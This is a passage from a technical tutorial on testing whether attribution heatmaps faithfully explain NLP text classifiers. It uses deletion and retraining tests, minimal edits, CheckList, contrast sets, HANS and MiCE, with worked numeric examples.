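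These figures may exaggerate the practical problem, because τ gives every pair of words equal weight. Two heatmaps could both put "hate" first and still have a low τ because they order "this", "film" and "and" differently. Other measures use only the top of the ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes one that counts how many of the k most important features have the same rank in both explanations. This measure ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, so a word that counts strongly for the label ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly against it. A stricter version also requires the signs to match.

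*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most disagreement between methods to how they measure an effect, and less to their quality. Its comparison of existing methods used a table of criminal-justice records, not text, but the "not good" example shows that the same can happen with text. A developer cannot tell from the disagreement alone which heatmap to trust.

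### Why agreement is not proof

The two highest values in the table are for pairs of related methods. Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so if one method in a pair misrepresents the model, the other may well do so in the same way. Methods with quite different formulas can also agree and still leave the developer's question unanswered. In the "not good" example, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME agreed with one another on models A and C, but their scores did not distinguish the two models.

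*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats agreement between explanations as a training objective, so developers can deliberately increase it. That may be useful if it produces a simpler model. But the agreement then partly reflects the training objective, so it is less useful as independent confirmation.

Neely and colleagues object to judging a new method by its agreement with existing ones, because none of those is an established standard. They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match human intuition. This would measure the plausibility of an explanation rather than its faithfulness.

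Agreement may still have some value. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on artificial texts in which there was nothing to learn. In one data set, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They trained ten versions of each model and recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. With no useful cue, the highest score should fall on each position about equally often. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's highest scores were instead heavily concentrated at the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread them more evenly across positions but put them on full stops more often than on commas.

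Both methods explained the same trained models, so the difference between them comes from the methods. It is harder to say that either preference is wrong. A model trained on random labels can still respond to the first token, even though this doesn't help it with new texts, and a heatmap that showed this would be faithful. Kamp and colleagues also found signs that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased. If five heatmaps highlight "hate" and a sixth highlights the opening "I", this is a weak reason to suspect the sixth.

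### Deletion tests

Instead of comparing heatmaps with each other, a developer can compare one with the model's behaviour. DeYoung and colleagues popularised two measures for this in 2020. Both begin with the probability of the predicted label for the full text. The developer then selects the highest-scoring words, for example the top third, and runs the classifier on the text without them and on those words alone:

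comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words only)

A high comprehensiveness score means the prediction depended on the selected words. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the selected words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Kamp and colleagues give the right formulas but swap the descriptions in the accompanying text.

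The test also needs a comparison with random words, since deleting a third of a text may change the prediction whichever words it removes. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for "negative":

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Without the top words | 0.40 |
| Only the top words | 0.85 |
| Without as many random words (average) | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Although both scores look excellent, deleting random words lowers the probability by 0.35 on average, which is 70% of the drop from deleting the top words. Only the remaining 0.15 is due to the heatmap's choice of words. Measured on the score before the sigmoid, random deletion accounts for 77% of the drop. The spread of the random results also matters, because if one random deletion in five brought the probability down to 0.40, the result for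 the top words would be unremarkable.

Sufficiency needs its own baseline, which is the classifier's output when every word is missing. If that output already gives "negative" a probability of 0.80, then 0.85 for the top words is much less impressive. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) mentions a correction from 2020 that rescales both measures by the results with full information and with none. With this correction, the top words would recover (0.85 − 0.80)/(0.90 − 0.80), or half of what the full text adds.

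The two measures together can also reveal a missed cue. Suppose "hate" and "I wanted to" are each enough for the label "negative", and the heatmap highlights only "hate". Keeping "hate" alone preserves the prediction, so sufficiency is good. Deleting it barely changes the prediction, so comprehensiveness is poor. The developer should then look for a second cue among the words that aren't highlighted. Good comprehensiveness with poor sufficiency suggests that the highlighted words work only in combination with others.

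Both measures score a set of words as a whole, so a set of three can score well even if only one of them matters and the other two are false alarms.

### Results on three tasks

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues applied a deletion test to BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They used three tasks (NLI, film reviews and tweets) and trained five versions of each model. They masked 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, starting with the words that an explanation method scored highest. At each step they measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and they summarised the resulting curve by the area under it. If the highest-scoring words are the ones the model needs, F1 falls quickly and the area is small.

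The BERT results include two versions of gradient times input. One averages the products for each word and the other takes their norm, and neither adds them up.

| Order of masking | NLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient times input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
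| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |

On NLI and tweets, taking the norm of the gradient-times-input products worked best by far, while averaging them did about as well as ordering the words at random. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Readers can't judge a heatmap if the developer reports only "gradient times input" and not how the products were combined.

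On the film reviews, no method did appreciably better than random. The gradient norm did best, at 49.05, and leave-one-out did much worse than random. Atanasova and colleagues think the cause is length. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, compared with about 20 for the tweets, and removing one word among hundreds is unlikely to have much effect. The results are also less certain, because there were only 199 test reviews and the area varied considerably between training runs.

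Atanasova and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods overall, partly based on four other tests. One of these compared the heatmaps with words that people had marked as important. Heatmaps that closely matched people's choices did not reliably do well in the deletion test, which supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities.

### The off-distribution objection

Deletion tests, like Shapley values, require running the classifier on text with words missing. If the probability falls, the deleted words may have been important, or the classifier may be responding unpredictably to the gap. Hase and colleagues raised this problem for the evaluation of explanations in 2021 (cited by Kamp and colleagues). Earlier evidence came from Feng and colleagues in 2018. According to Atanasova and colleagues, the 2018 study found that models remained confident after losing most of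 their input, even when the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people.

This weakens both measures. A confident prediction from two leftover words gives a good sufficiency score, but it may be weak evidence of how the model handles the whole sentence. Comprehensiveness looks good when confidence drops after deletion, but the gap left in the sentence may have caused the drop.

Comparing with random deletions helps because those texts are broken too, though they may not be broken in the same way. In the example review, deleting "hate" removes the main verb, while deleting "this" leaves an almost normal text. If the heatmap tends to select verbs and adjectives and the random deletions often remove words like "this", grammar could still explain the remaining difference of 0.15 in the invented case. A fairer comparison would delete random words of the same parts of speech as those the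 heatmap selects.

The altered text is also more unfamiliar to some models than to others. BERT saw mask tokens in pretraining, when it learned to fill in masked words, but ordinary classifier training doesn't teach it which label to give a text that contains them.

### Removal and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The developer first trains a classifier, computes heatmaps for both the training and test texts, and masks the same fraction of top words in each text. The developer then trains a new classifier on the masked training texts, measures its accuracy on the masked test texts, and repeats the procedure with random words for comparison. Because the new classifier is trained on masked texts, the masks in the test texts are no longer unfamiliar input.

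Wagner and Foster used this procedure with BERT on reviews of restaurants and laptops. The classifier labelled the sentiment towards one aspect, such as the service, as positive, negative or neutral. They compared LIME with the norm version of gradient times input and averaged the results over 12 training runs. Accuracy was 84.6% with the full text. It was still 69.3% with every word masked, because the classifier continued to receive the name of the aspect and the length of the sentence.

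| Words selected by | Accuracy with only the top 25% | Accuracy without the top 25% |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Gradient times input, norm | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Random choice | 72.2% | 80.8% |

The quarter of the words that LIME selected recovered 13.3 of the 15.3 percentage points of accuracy that separate the full text from no text. Without those words, accuracy was no better than with no text. The gradient method was clearly better than chance but worse than LIME. Atanasova and colleagues had found the reverse ranking on NLI and tweets with nearly the same two methods, but their tasks and settings differed, and their test did not involve retraining. Bastings and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations led to differing recommendations, and they used planted shortcuts because those provide a known answer.

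Wagner and Foster argue that retraining changes how one measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency but not what they measure, though another of their results counts against this. When they trained classifiers on only the words that human annotators had marked as expressing the relevant sentiment, accuracy rose to 90.1%, from 84.6% for the full text. They conclude that the original classifier was not making full use of these words. So a word can be very useful to a retrained classifier even if the original one made poor use of it.

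A faithful heatmap can also fail this test. Suppose "hate" and "I wanted to" usually occur together in negative reviews, and the original classifier relies only on "hate". A heatmap that highlights "hate" is faithful. But after the developer masks "hate" everywhere and retrains, the new classifier learns to use "I wanted to" instead, and accuracy hardly falls. Retraining therefore measures how much information about the label is found only in the selected words. This is a property of the data and the training procedure, and it doesn't establish which words the original classifier used.

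A variant that Andreas Madsen and others proposed in 2022 deals with part of this problem. It masks a few words, retrains the classifier, computes new heatmaps and repeats. In the example, the second round of heatmaps could highlight "I wanted to", and the next round of masking would remove it. But those later heatmaps explain the retrained classifiers, not the one that made the original mistake.

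The masks can also become a cue. When Wagner and Foster masked all the sentiment expressions, accuracy was 3.8 points higher than with no words. They trace 3.1 of those points to neutral sentences, which often contain no sentiment expressions and so had no masks. The classifier may have learned that a sentence without masks is neutral. Masks chosen from a heatmap could leak information in a similar way, because the original model's prediction influences which words are masked.

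### Training the classifier to expect gaps

Madsen and colleagues favour the alternative of including masted texts when training the classifier that people will use. A deletion test then applies to that classifier directly. They credit work from 2024 with applying the idea to fine-tuning, the stage in which developers adapt an existing model to a task. The method doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because training it further on masked texts produces a new model, which may rely on different cues.

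Madsen and colleagues build this requirement into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the largest error the user will accept. The second condition, validity, requires the changes to be of a kind the model was trained to handle.

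Whether a heatmap meets the first condition depends on which changes the user has in mind. In model A, which gave "not good" a score of −1.5, leave-one-out exactly predicts the effect of deleting "good", while the Shapley value is off by 1.5. If both words are deleted, the Shapley values, which add up to −1.5, correctly predict a score of 0 for the empty text. The leave-one-out scores add up to −4.5 and wrongly predict a score of +3.

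The definition is useful because it requires the user to specify which changes the heatmap should predict. Validity is a matter of degree, though. A classifier trained on texts with one word in ten masked may still behave oddly when nine in ten are masked.

Masking a word differs from removing it, even when the model is familiar with the mask. In "I wanted to [mask] this film and could not", a well-trained model may infer that the missing verb is probably "hate" or "love" and predict a label accordingly. The test then measures how much the prediction changes when the exact verb is in the input instead of the mask. Replacing "hate" with another verb avoids leaving a blank, but the result depends on which verb the developer chooses.

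## Minimal edits: negation, paraphrase and replacement tests

A minimal edit is the smallest change to a text that alters the one property under test. Replacing a word, unlike deleting it, can leave a sentence that a person might have written, so a good minimal edit mostly avoids the problems caused by gaps and masks. The edited text also has a correct label. Most readers would agree on the label for "I wanted to resist this film and could not", but nobody can say what label it deserves once "resist" is deleted.

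A label-preserving edit should not change the model's prediction. If it does, the model relies on something that has no bearing on the label. A label-changing edit reverses the correct label, so the prediction should flip too. If it doesn't, the model either ignores the words that determine the label or gives them too little weight.

If the model misclassifies the original text, an edit that changes the correct label makes an unchanged prediction right. The developer therefore has to look at how far the output moves, not at whether the answer is correct.

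### The example review, edited

Suppose a developer runs four versions of the example review through the classifier. All the numbers here are invented.

| Text | Correct label | Probability of "negative" | Score before the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted to hate this film and could not | positive | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| I wanted to **resist** this film and could not | positive | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| I **expected** to hate this film and could not | positive | 0.34 | −0.66 |
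| I wanted to hate this film **and did** | negative | 0.93 | 2.59 |

Replacing "hate" lowers the score by 0.50, and replacing "wanted" lowers it by 2.98, about six times as much. The new ending reverses the meaning of the review but raises the score by only 0.27.

So the model relies on the construction "I wanted to" as a shortcut and hardly uses the ending. The heatmap was also wrong, because it put its strongest colour on "hate" and missed that construction. A developer who believed the heatmap might have added more positive reviews containing "hate" to the training data, and that could well have left the error in place.

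This verdict could be wrong if the model treats "resist" as a negative word in its own right. Replacing "hate" with "resist" would then change little even if the model relied on "hate". A stronger test is "I wanted to praise this film and could not", for which the correct label is negative. A model that relied on "hate" should become much less confident of "negative", while one that relied on the construction should stay near 0.91 and be right for the wrong reason.

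The other doubt concerns "expected". Reviewers often write "I expected to hate this film" before saying that they loved it, so the drop to 0.34 could come from adding a positive construction rather than from removing a negative one. Testing "I tried to hate" and "I planned to hate" would help separate these explanations. If several replacements lower the score by a similar amount, the loss of "wanted" is the most likely cause.

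The same edits could have confirmed the heatmap. Suppose "resist" had brought the probability down to 0.24 and "expected" had left it at 0.88. The model would then rely on "hate", as the heatmap shows, and the only fault would be in the model.

Replacing both words at once separates two further cases. The table assumes a heatmap that highlights only "hate".

| Replace "hate" | Replace "wanted" | Replace both | The model relies on | The heatmap |
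|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | Large change | Large change | The construction | False alarm on "hate", misses the construction |
| Large change | Small change | Large change | "Hate" | Right |
| Large change | Large change | Large change | Both | Right about "hate", misses the construction |
| Small change | Small change | Large change | Either one, since each is enough | Right about "hate", misses the construction |
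| Small change | Small change | Small change | Something else | False alarm on "hate", misses the real cue |

The fourth row is easy to misread. Someone who tried only single replacements would conclude that neither cue mattered.

The ending needs a separate judgement, and probabilities can mislead there. The original review already has a probability of 0.91, so "and did" can add at most 0.09. If the new ending had raised the probability to 0.995, the rise would look trivial, but the score would have gone from 2.31 to 5.29, as large a change as replacing "wanted" produced. Such a model would be using the ending but giving it too little weight, which is a different fault from ignoring it.

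### A negation test that a bad model can pass

*Exploring a Sentiment Classifier* is a short tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, an open-source program from Google that displays heatmaps and lets users edit texts. The tutorial tests how well a BERT classifier handles negation in SST sentences, which come from film reviews. The classifier gets 91% of the 67 sentences containing the word "not" right, slightly above its overall accuracy.

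The tutorial then examines one negative sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Heatmaps mark "not" and "ultimate" as important. When the user deletes "not", the prediction becomes strongly positive, and the tutorial concludes that the model handles negation correctly.

Deleting "not" is a good edit because it leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The result shows that the model relies on "not", but a model can do that without handling negation. For example, an invented model might only add up word scores, with +2 for "ultimate", −3 for "not" and 0 for everything else. It gives the original sentence a score of −1, which is a 0.27 probability of being positive. Without "not", the score is +2 and the probability is 0.88. This model flips as the tutorial's model did, although it treats "not" as just another negative word, like model C in the "not good"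 arithmetic.

Testing "not bad" distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose the additive model scores "not" at −3, "bad" at −2 and every other word at 0. It gives "It's not a bad gangster movie" a score of −5, and deleting "not" raises the score to −2. If a model handles negation correctly, the deletion should lower its score, because "It's a bad gangster movie" is the more negative sentence. The direction of the change is informative even if the label stays the same.

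The 91% is not conclusive either. It is 61 of 67 sentences, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 96%. The tutorial also does not report how many of the 67 have negative sentiment. If most do, a model that treats "not" as a bad word will score well. Many negations do not affect the sentiment, as in the sentences Barnes and colleagues collected, so a model can also score well by ignoring the word.

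### CheckList and the different forms of negation

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the "not bad" test on a large scale. Their method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where programmers test a program's functions one by one. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test makes edits that preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes an edit that should push the prediction one way. For example, the model should not rate a tweet about an airline as more positive after "You are lame." is added to it.

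Templates supply the quantity. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" becomes hundreds of sentences once the tester fills each slot from a list.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the November 2019 versions of three commercial sentiment services, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. The table gives the percentage of examples each model failed.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
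|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT passed nearly 87% of the "not poor" tests, which is evidence against the theory that it treats "not" simply as a negative word. But the tests were lenient, because a prediction only had to be positive or neutral to pass, and for BERT and RoBERTa "neutral" meant any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds.

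The sentence about the plane has almost the same structure as the example review. It expresses a negative attitude and negates it at the end. BERT failed 84.8% of such sentences, so a BERT classifier that ignores "and could not" would not be unusual. RoBERTa failed only 7.2%, so a developer can't infer the fault from the type of sentence and has to test the model in question.

BERT and RoBERTa did worst in the last row, but probably for reasons that have little to do with negation. BERT also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without any "not", such as "The company is Australian.", and RoBERTa failed on 81.8%. Both models had learned only the labels positive and negative, and rarely produced anything in between. Without the plain sentences for comparison, a tester would have wrongly blamed negation.

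The same BERT model scored 91.5% on the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, almost exactly the figure in the tutorial. A model with this score can still fail most tests of one common form of negation, so the score is weak evidence that a model handles negation well.

The invariance tests showed that the models relied on words that should not matter. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines, such as "Cuba" for "Canada", changed 20.8% of the predictions from Google's service and 7.6% of BERT's. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, which excludes texts that were already borderline.

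They also studied what testers gain from the method. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average, with about 7 examples in each, and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities and the templates wrote 13.5 tests, with about 198 examples in each, and found 6.2 such bugs. People without templates often tested the right abilities, including negation, but with too few different examples to expose the fault.

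### Label-changing edits by people

Templates produce simpler, tidier sentences than those in real reviews. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit real test examples by hand. A contrast set consists of an original example and one or more slightly edited versions, which usually have a different correct label. Most edits took one to three minutes.

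They scored each model on the edited examples and on consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. On IMDB, a BERT classifier scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on 488 edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder or badly labelled.

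If the 93.8% also holds for the 488 originals, the model got about 6% of the originals and 16% of the edited reviews wrong. These add up to 22%, which is also the share of inconsistent pairs, so the model can hardly ever have got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly every inconsistent pair, it got exactly one version right. Since there are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, the model must have given both versions the same label in these pairs, which means it did not react enough to the edit to change its label.

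A one-word edit can also change the correct label. In a data set on debates, the model must classify an argument as supporting or opposing a claim. Replacing "worn" with "banned" in a claim about school uniforms turns an opposing argument into a supporting one. A RoBERTa model scored 90.3% on the original examples and 85.7% on the edited ones.

Gardner and colleagues insist that experts write the edits without watching a model's output, because otherwise the set comes to reflect that model's quirks. A developer investigating one error can't follow this rule completely, but can write down the edits, and what each account of the error predicts for them, before running any. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying replacements until one supports the heatmap. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has learned the right rule,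 because nobody can write every possible edit.

A year earlier, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. Some of the edits were tiny. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", which switched the label from positive to negative but kept the word "fantastic".

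Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews, on the revised versions of those reviews, or on both. The table gives accuracy in percent on original and revised test reviews.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SVM) | Original | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| LSTM | Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| BERT | Original | 87.4 | 82.2 |
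| Linear model (SVM) | Revised | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Linear model (SVM) | Both | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| BERT | Both | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A classifier that used only the unedited words would give each revised review the same label as its original, so its accuracy would fall from 80% on the originals to 20% on the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues instead compare the linear model's 51% with random guessing. Compared with 20%, the 51% suggests that the model used some of the words that people changed and some that they left alone.

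The unedited words also carry information about the label. Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left. The linear model reached 57.8% accuracy and the LSTM 60.2%, although the remaining text was compatible with either label. The linear models gave high weights to words such as "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones. People reversing a review's sentiment have no reason to change the film's genre, so "horror" appears equally often under both labels when the original and edited reviews are combined, and it no longer helps predict the label.

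The NLI part of the study checks the method on a model with a known fault, an LSTM that was given only the second sentence of each pair. It still labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. On pairs where workers had rewritten the first sentence so that a different label applied, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, far below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. The test exposed the fault because the model could not respond to edits in a sentence it did not receive.

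### HANS and the meaning of a score below chance

Testers can also build examples in which a suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for word overlap in NLI. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two people in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the second. In both pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second, so a model that relies on overlap will answer "entailment" for both.

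The test set, called HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: the first sentence entails any sentence made from its words.
- Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

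McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each version, five in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from every template. They tested BERT and three older types of network, all trained for NLI on MNLI. All four were nearly always correct when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

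A score near zero is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50%, which a model could get by guessing. To be almost always wrong, a model must be applying some rule consistently. That rule need not be word overlap, though. A model that answered "entailment" to every short, simple pair would get the same scores, and HANS cannot rule this out because every pair in it has complete overlap. Testing the model on comparable pairs with less overlap would distinguish the two rules.

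BERT did not follow the shortcut in every case, either. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The later experiment with 100 runs of BERT showed that even the 0% depended on the training run.

Crowd workers found HANS difficult too, averaging 76% accuracy, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so their errors do not resemble the models'.

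After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built on the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, so the networks were able to learn the distinction. High scores on these templates don't show that a model learned the general rule, however. When the added data included passive sentences that do not entail the second sentence but left out those that do, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive first sentence never entails the second.

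### Letting a program find the edit

All these tests begin with a suspicion about the model, and MiCE can produce one. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced this method, which searches for a small, fluent edit that makes the model choose a different label. The edit then serves as an explanation of why the model chose the original label and not the other.

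The search uses a second language model, T5, as an editor. The program first trains the editor to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. It then masks the words in the review that have the largest gradients, has the editor fill them in to fit the opposite label, and runs the classifier on the results. It tries masking different amounts of the text, up to 55%, to find the smallest amount that flips the prediction. It keeps the most promising candidates for up to three rounds and stops once the prediction flips.

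This worked for all 5,000 IMDB reviews tested, with edits that changed 17.3% of the words on average. Choosing the masked words at random instead of by gradient raised that figure to 25.7%. The gradients therefore helped locate words that mattered to this RoBERTa classifier, which is modest evidence in favour of gradient heatmaps, at least on average.

One MiCE edit exposed the model's use of ratings as a shortcut. A review praised a film's characters and its "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative. To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews for which MiCE had needed to change at most 5% of the words. When the target label was negative, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the tokens MiCE removed most disproportionately, and when it was positive,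 "4/10" ranked first.

It is debatable whether this edit preserves the label. A score of 4 out of 10 is evidence of what the reviewer thought, and the crowd workers in Kaushik's study also changed ratings when reversing reviews. The fault is that a short rating outweighed a paragraph of praise, just as "7 out of 10" outweighs criticism in the example from Bastings and colleagues.

MiCE edits also need careful reading because the words inserted most disproportionately to reach "positive" included "excellent" and "amazing". Adding "excellent" can outweigh almost anything else in the text, so a flip after such an insertion is weak evidence of what caused the original prediction. The removed words are better evidence. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the search does not guarantee the smallest edit, so part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction. A developer can check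 this by undoing the changes one at a time.

Edits that flip the model's prediction and edits that flip the correct label often fall in different places. On 76 reviews with human edits, MiCE changed 29.8% of the words that people had changed. This does not prove that the model relied on the wrong words, because people also differ in which words they change. When Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, an average of 25.5% of the positions edited by either worker were edited by both. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but both suggest that a review usually has several small edits that would reverse it.

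### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments so far used models from before 2021. Newer and larger models still have trouble with negation, although recent experiments measured this in question answering and sentence completion, not sentiment classification.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent open and commercial language models on questions and their negations. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same after negation, as when a model still answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

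Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured separately whether a model reacts to a negation and whether it reacts enough. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not", each with two possible completions. Six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, chose the correct completion for 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not" but for only 45% to 58% of those with it. Guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, so all six models would have passed a test that checked only whether the output responds to "not".

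The wording of a negation also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on sentences with the same meaning, depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the separate word "not". A developer who has tested "not happy" should therefore test "unhappy" as well.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six safety classifiers built on language models. The classifiers labelled texts as safe or unsafe, then labelled paraphrases that kept the original meaning. The label changed for fewer than 1% of paraphrases when the classifier had confidently labelled the original as safe, but for between 36% and 75% when it had confidently labelled the original as unsafe.

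This large difference has more than one possible cause. The classifiers may rely on particular alarming words, which a paraphrase removes. Or they may have confidently labelled only a few texts unsafe, many of which were actually safe but happened to contain wording that produced a high score. Almost any rewording would then lower the score. Rates such as 50.00% and 75.00% may reflect a small number of texts. Checking the correct labels of the texts whose predictions flipped would help distinguish between these causes.

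A flip rate alone also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of altered prompt changed about 19.5% of the labels for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. But accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for GPT, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong label to another.

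### What an edit changes besides the cue

Replacing "wanted" with "expected" removes one construction, but it also changes the meaning slightly, uses a longer word and may create a second familiar construction. Any of these side effects could change the model's output. No replacement can keep everything else fixed, so it helps to use several with different side effects and see what their results have in common.

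Even careful edits leave patterns that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier's drop in accuracy on revised reviews could therefore come partly from their unusual style. One remedy is a control edit, which changes about as many words as the original edit, in a similar style, but leaves the suspected cue in place.

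Paraphrases may also change the correct label. "Resist" is milder than "hate", and a reviewer who could not resist a film perhaps liked it more than one who could not hate it. If the probability of "negative" falls a little after this replacement, the model may be responding correctly to the difference. Someone who hasn't seen the original should therefore label the edited text. Ravuru and Srivastava have used language models to automate both the editing and this check.

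Some edits can't change the correct label, so if the model's answer changes, the error must be the model's. For example, if question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A, so swapping the two can't change the correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT nevertheless changed its answer for 4.4% of question pairs after the swap, and RoBERTa for 2.2%.

### Comparing many texts in pairs

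Running the same model again on the same edited review gives the same 0.34, but what that result means is uncertain. Trying many replacements in that review shows which property of the phrase matters there, and repeating one of them across many reviews shows whether the model relies on the phrase in general.

For the second purpose, the developer collects reviews that contain the phrase, edits each one and records the change in score:

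dⱼ = score(edited review j) − score(original review j)

The average of these changes estimates the effect of the edit, and its 95% confidence interval is

average ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the changes, n is the number of reviews and t is close to 2 unless n is small.

In an invented example, a developer replaces "I wanted to" in 40 reviews. The score for "negative" falls by 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 across the changes. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to −0.6, so the phrase very probably matters. If the developer had ignored the pairing and compared the average score of the originals with that of the edited reviews, the interval would have been wider. With a standard deviation of 3.0 in each group, it would run from −2.5 to +0.1, and the effect could be zero. Pairing helps because it compares each review with its own edited version, which removes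 the differences between enthusiastic and hostile reviews.

The same 40 reviews should also receive a control edit, such as replacing an equally common phrase that has no known link to either label. If that lowers the score by 1.0, most of the 1.2 comes from making any edit at all. If the developer compares labels instead of scores, they should count changes from negative to positive and from positive to negative separately. Changes mostly in one direction are evidence of a cue, but similar numbers in both directions may only reflect borderline texts.

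The formula assumes that the reviews are independent, but sentences made from the same template are not. A thousand sentences that differ only in their nouns are closer to one test repeated than to a thousand tests. BERT's accuracy on HANS ranged from 0% to 49% across templates where the same family of shortcuts gives the wrong answer, so we learn more by adding new templates than by adding sentences to an old one.

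An average can also hide large differences between reviews. If the phrase raises the score by 2 in half of the reviews and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average change is 0 even though the model relies on the phrase in every review. In the invented case, the score fell by 1.2 on average, but by 2.98 in the example review when "expected" replaced "wanted". A developer deciding whether to retrain the model should use the results from the 40 reviews, but an explanation of the error in the example review has to be based on edits to that review.

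## Evidence from the training data, checked against the model

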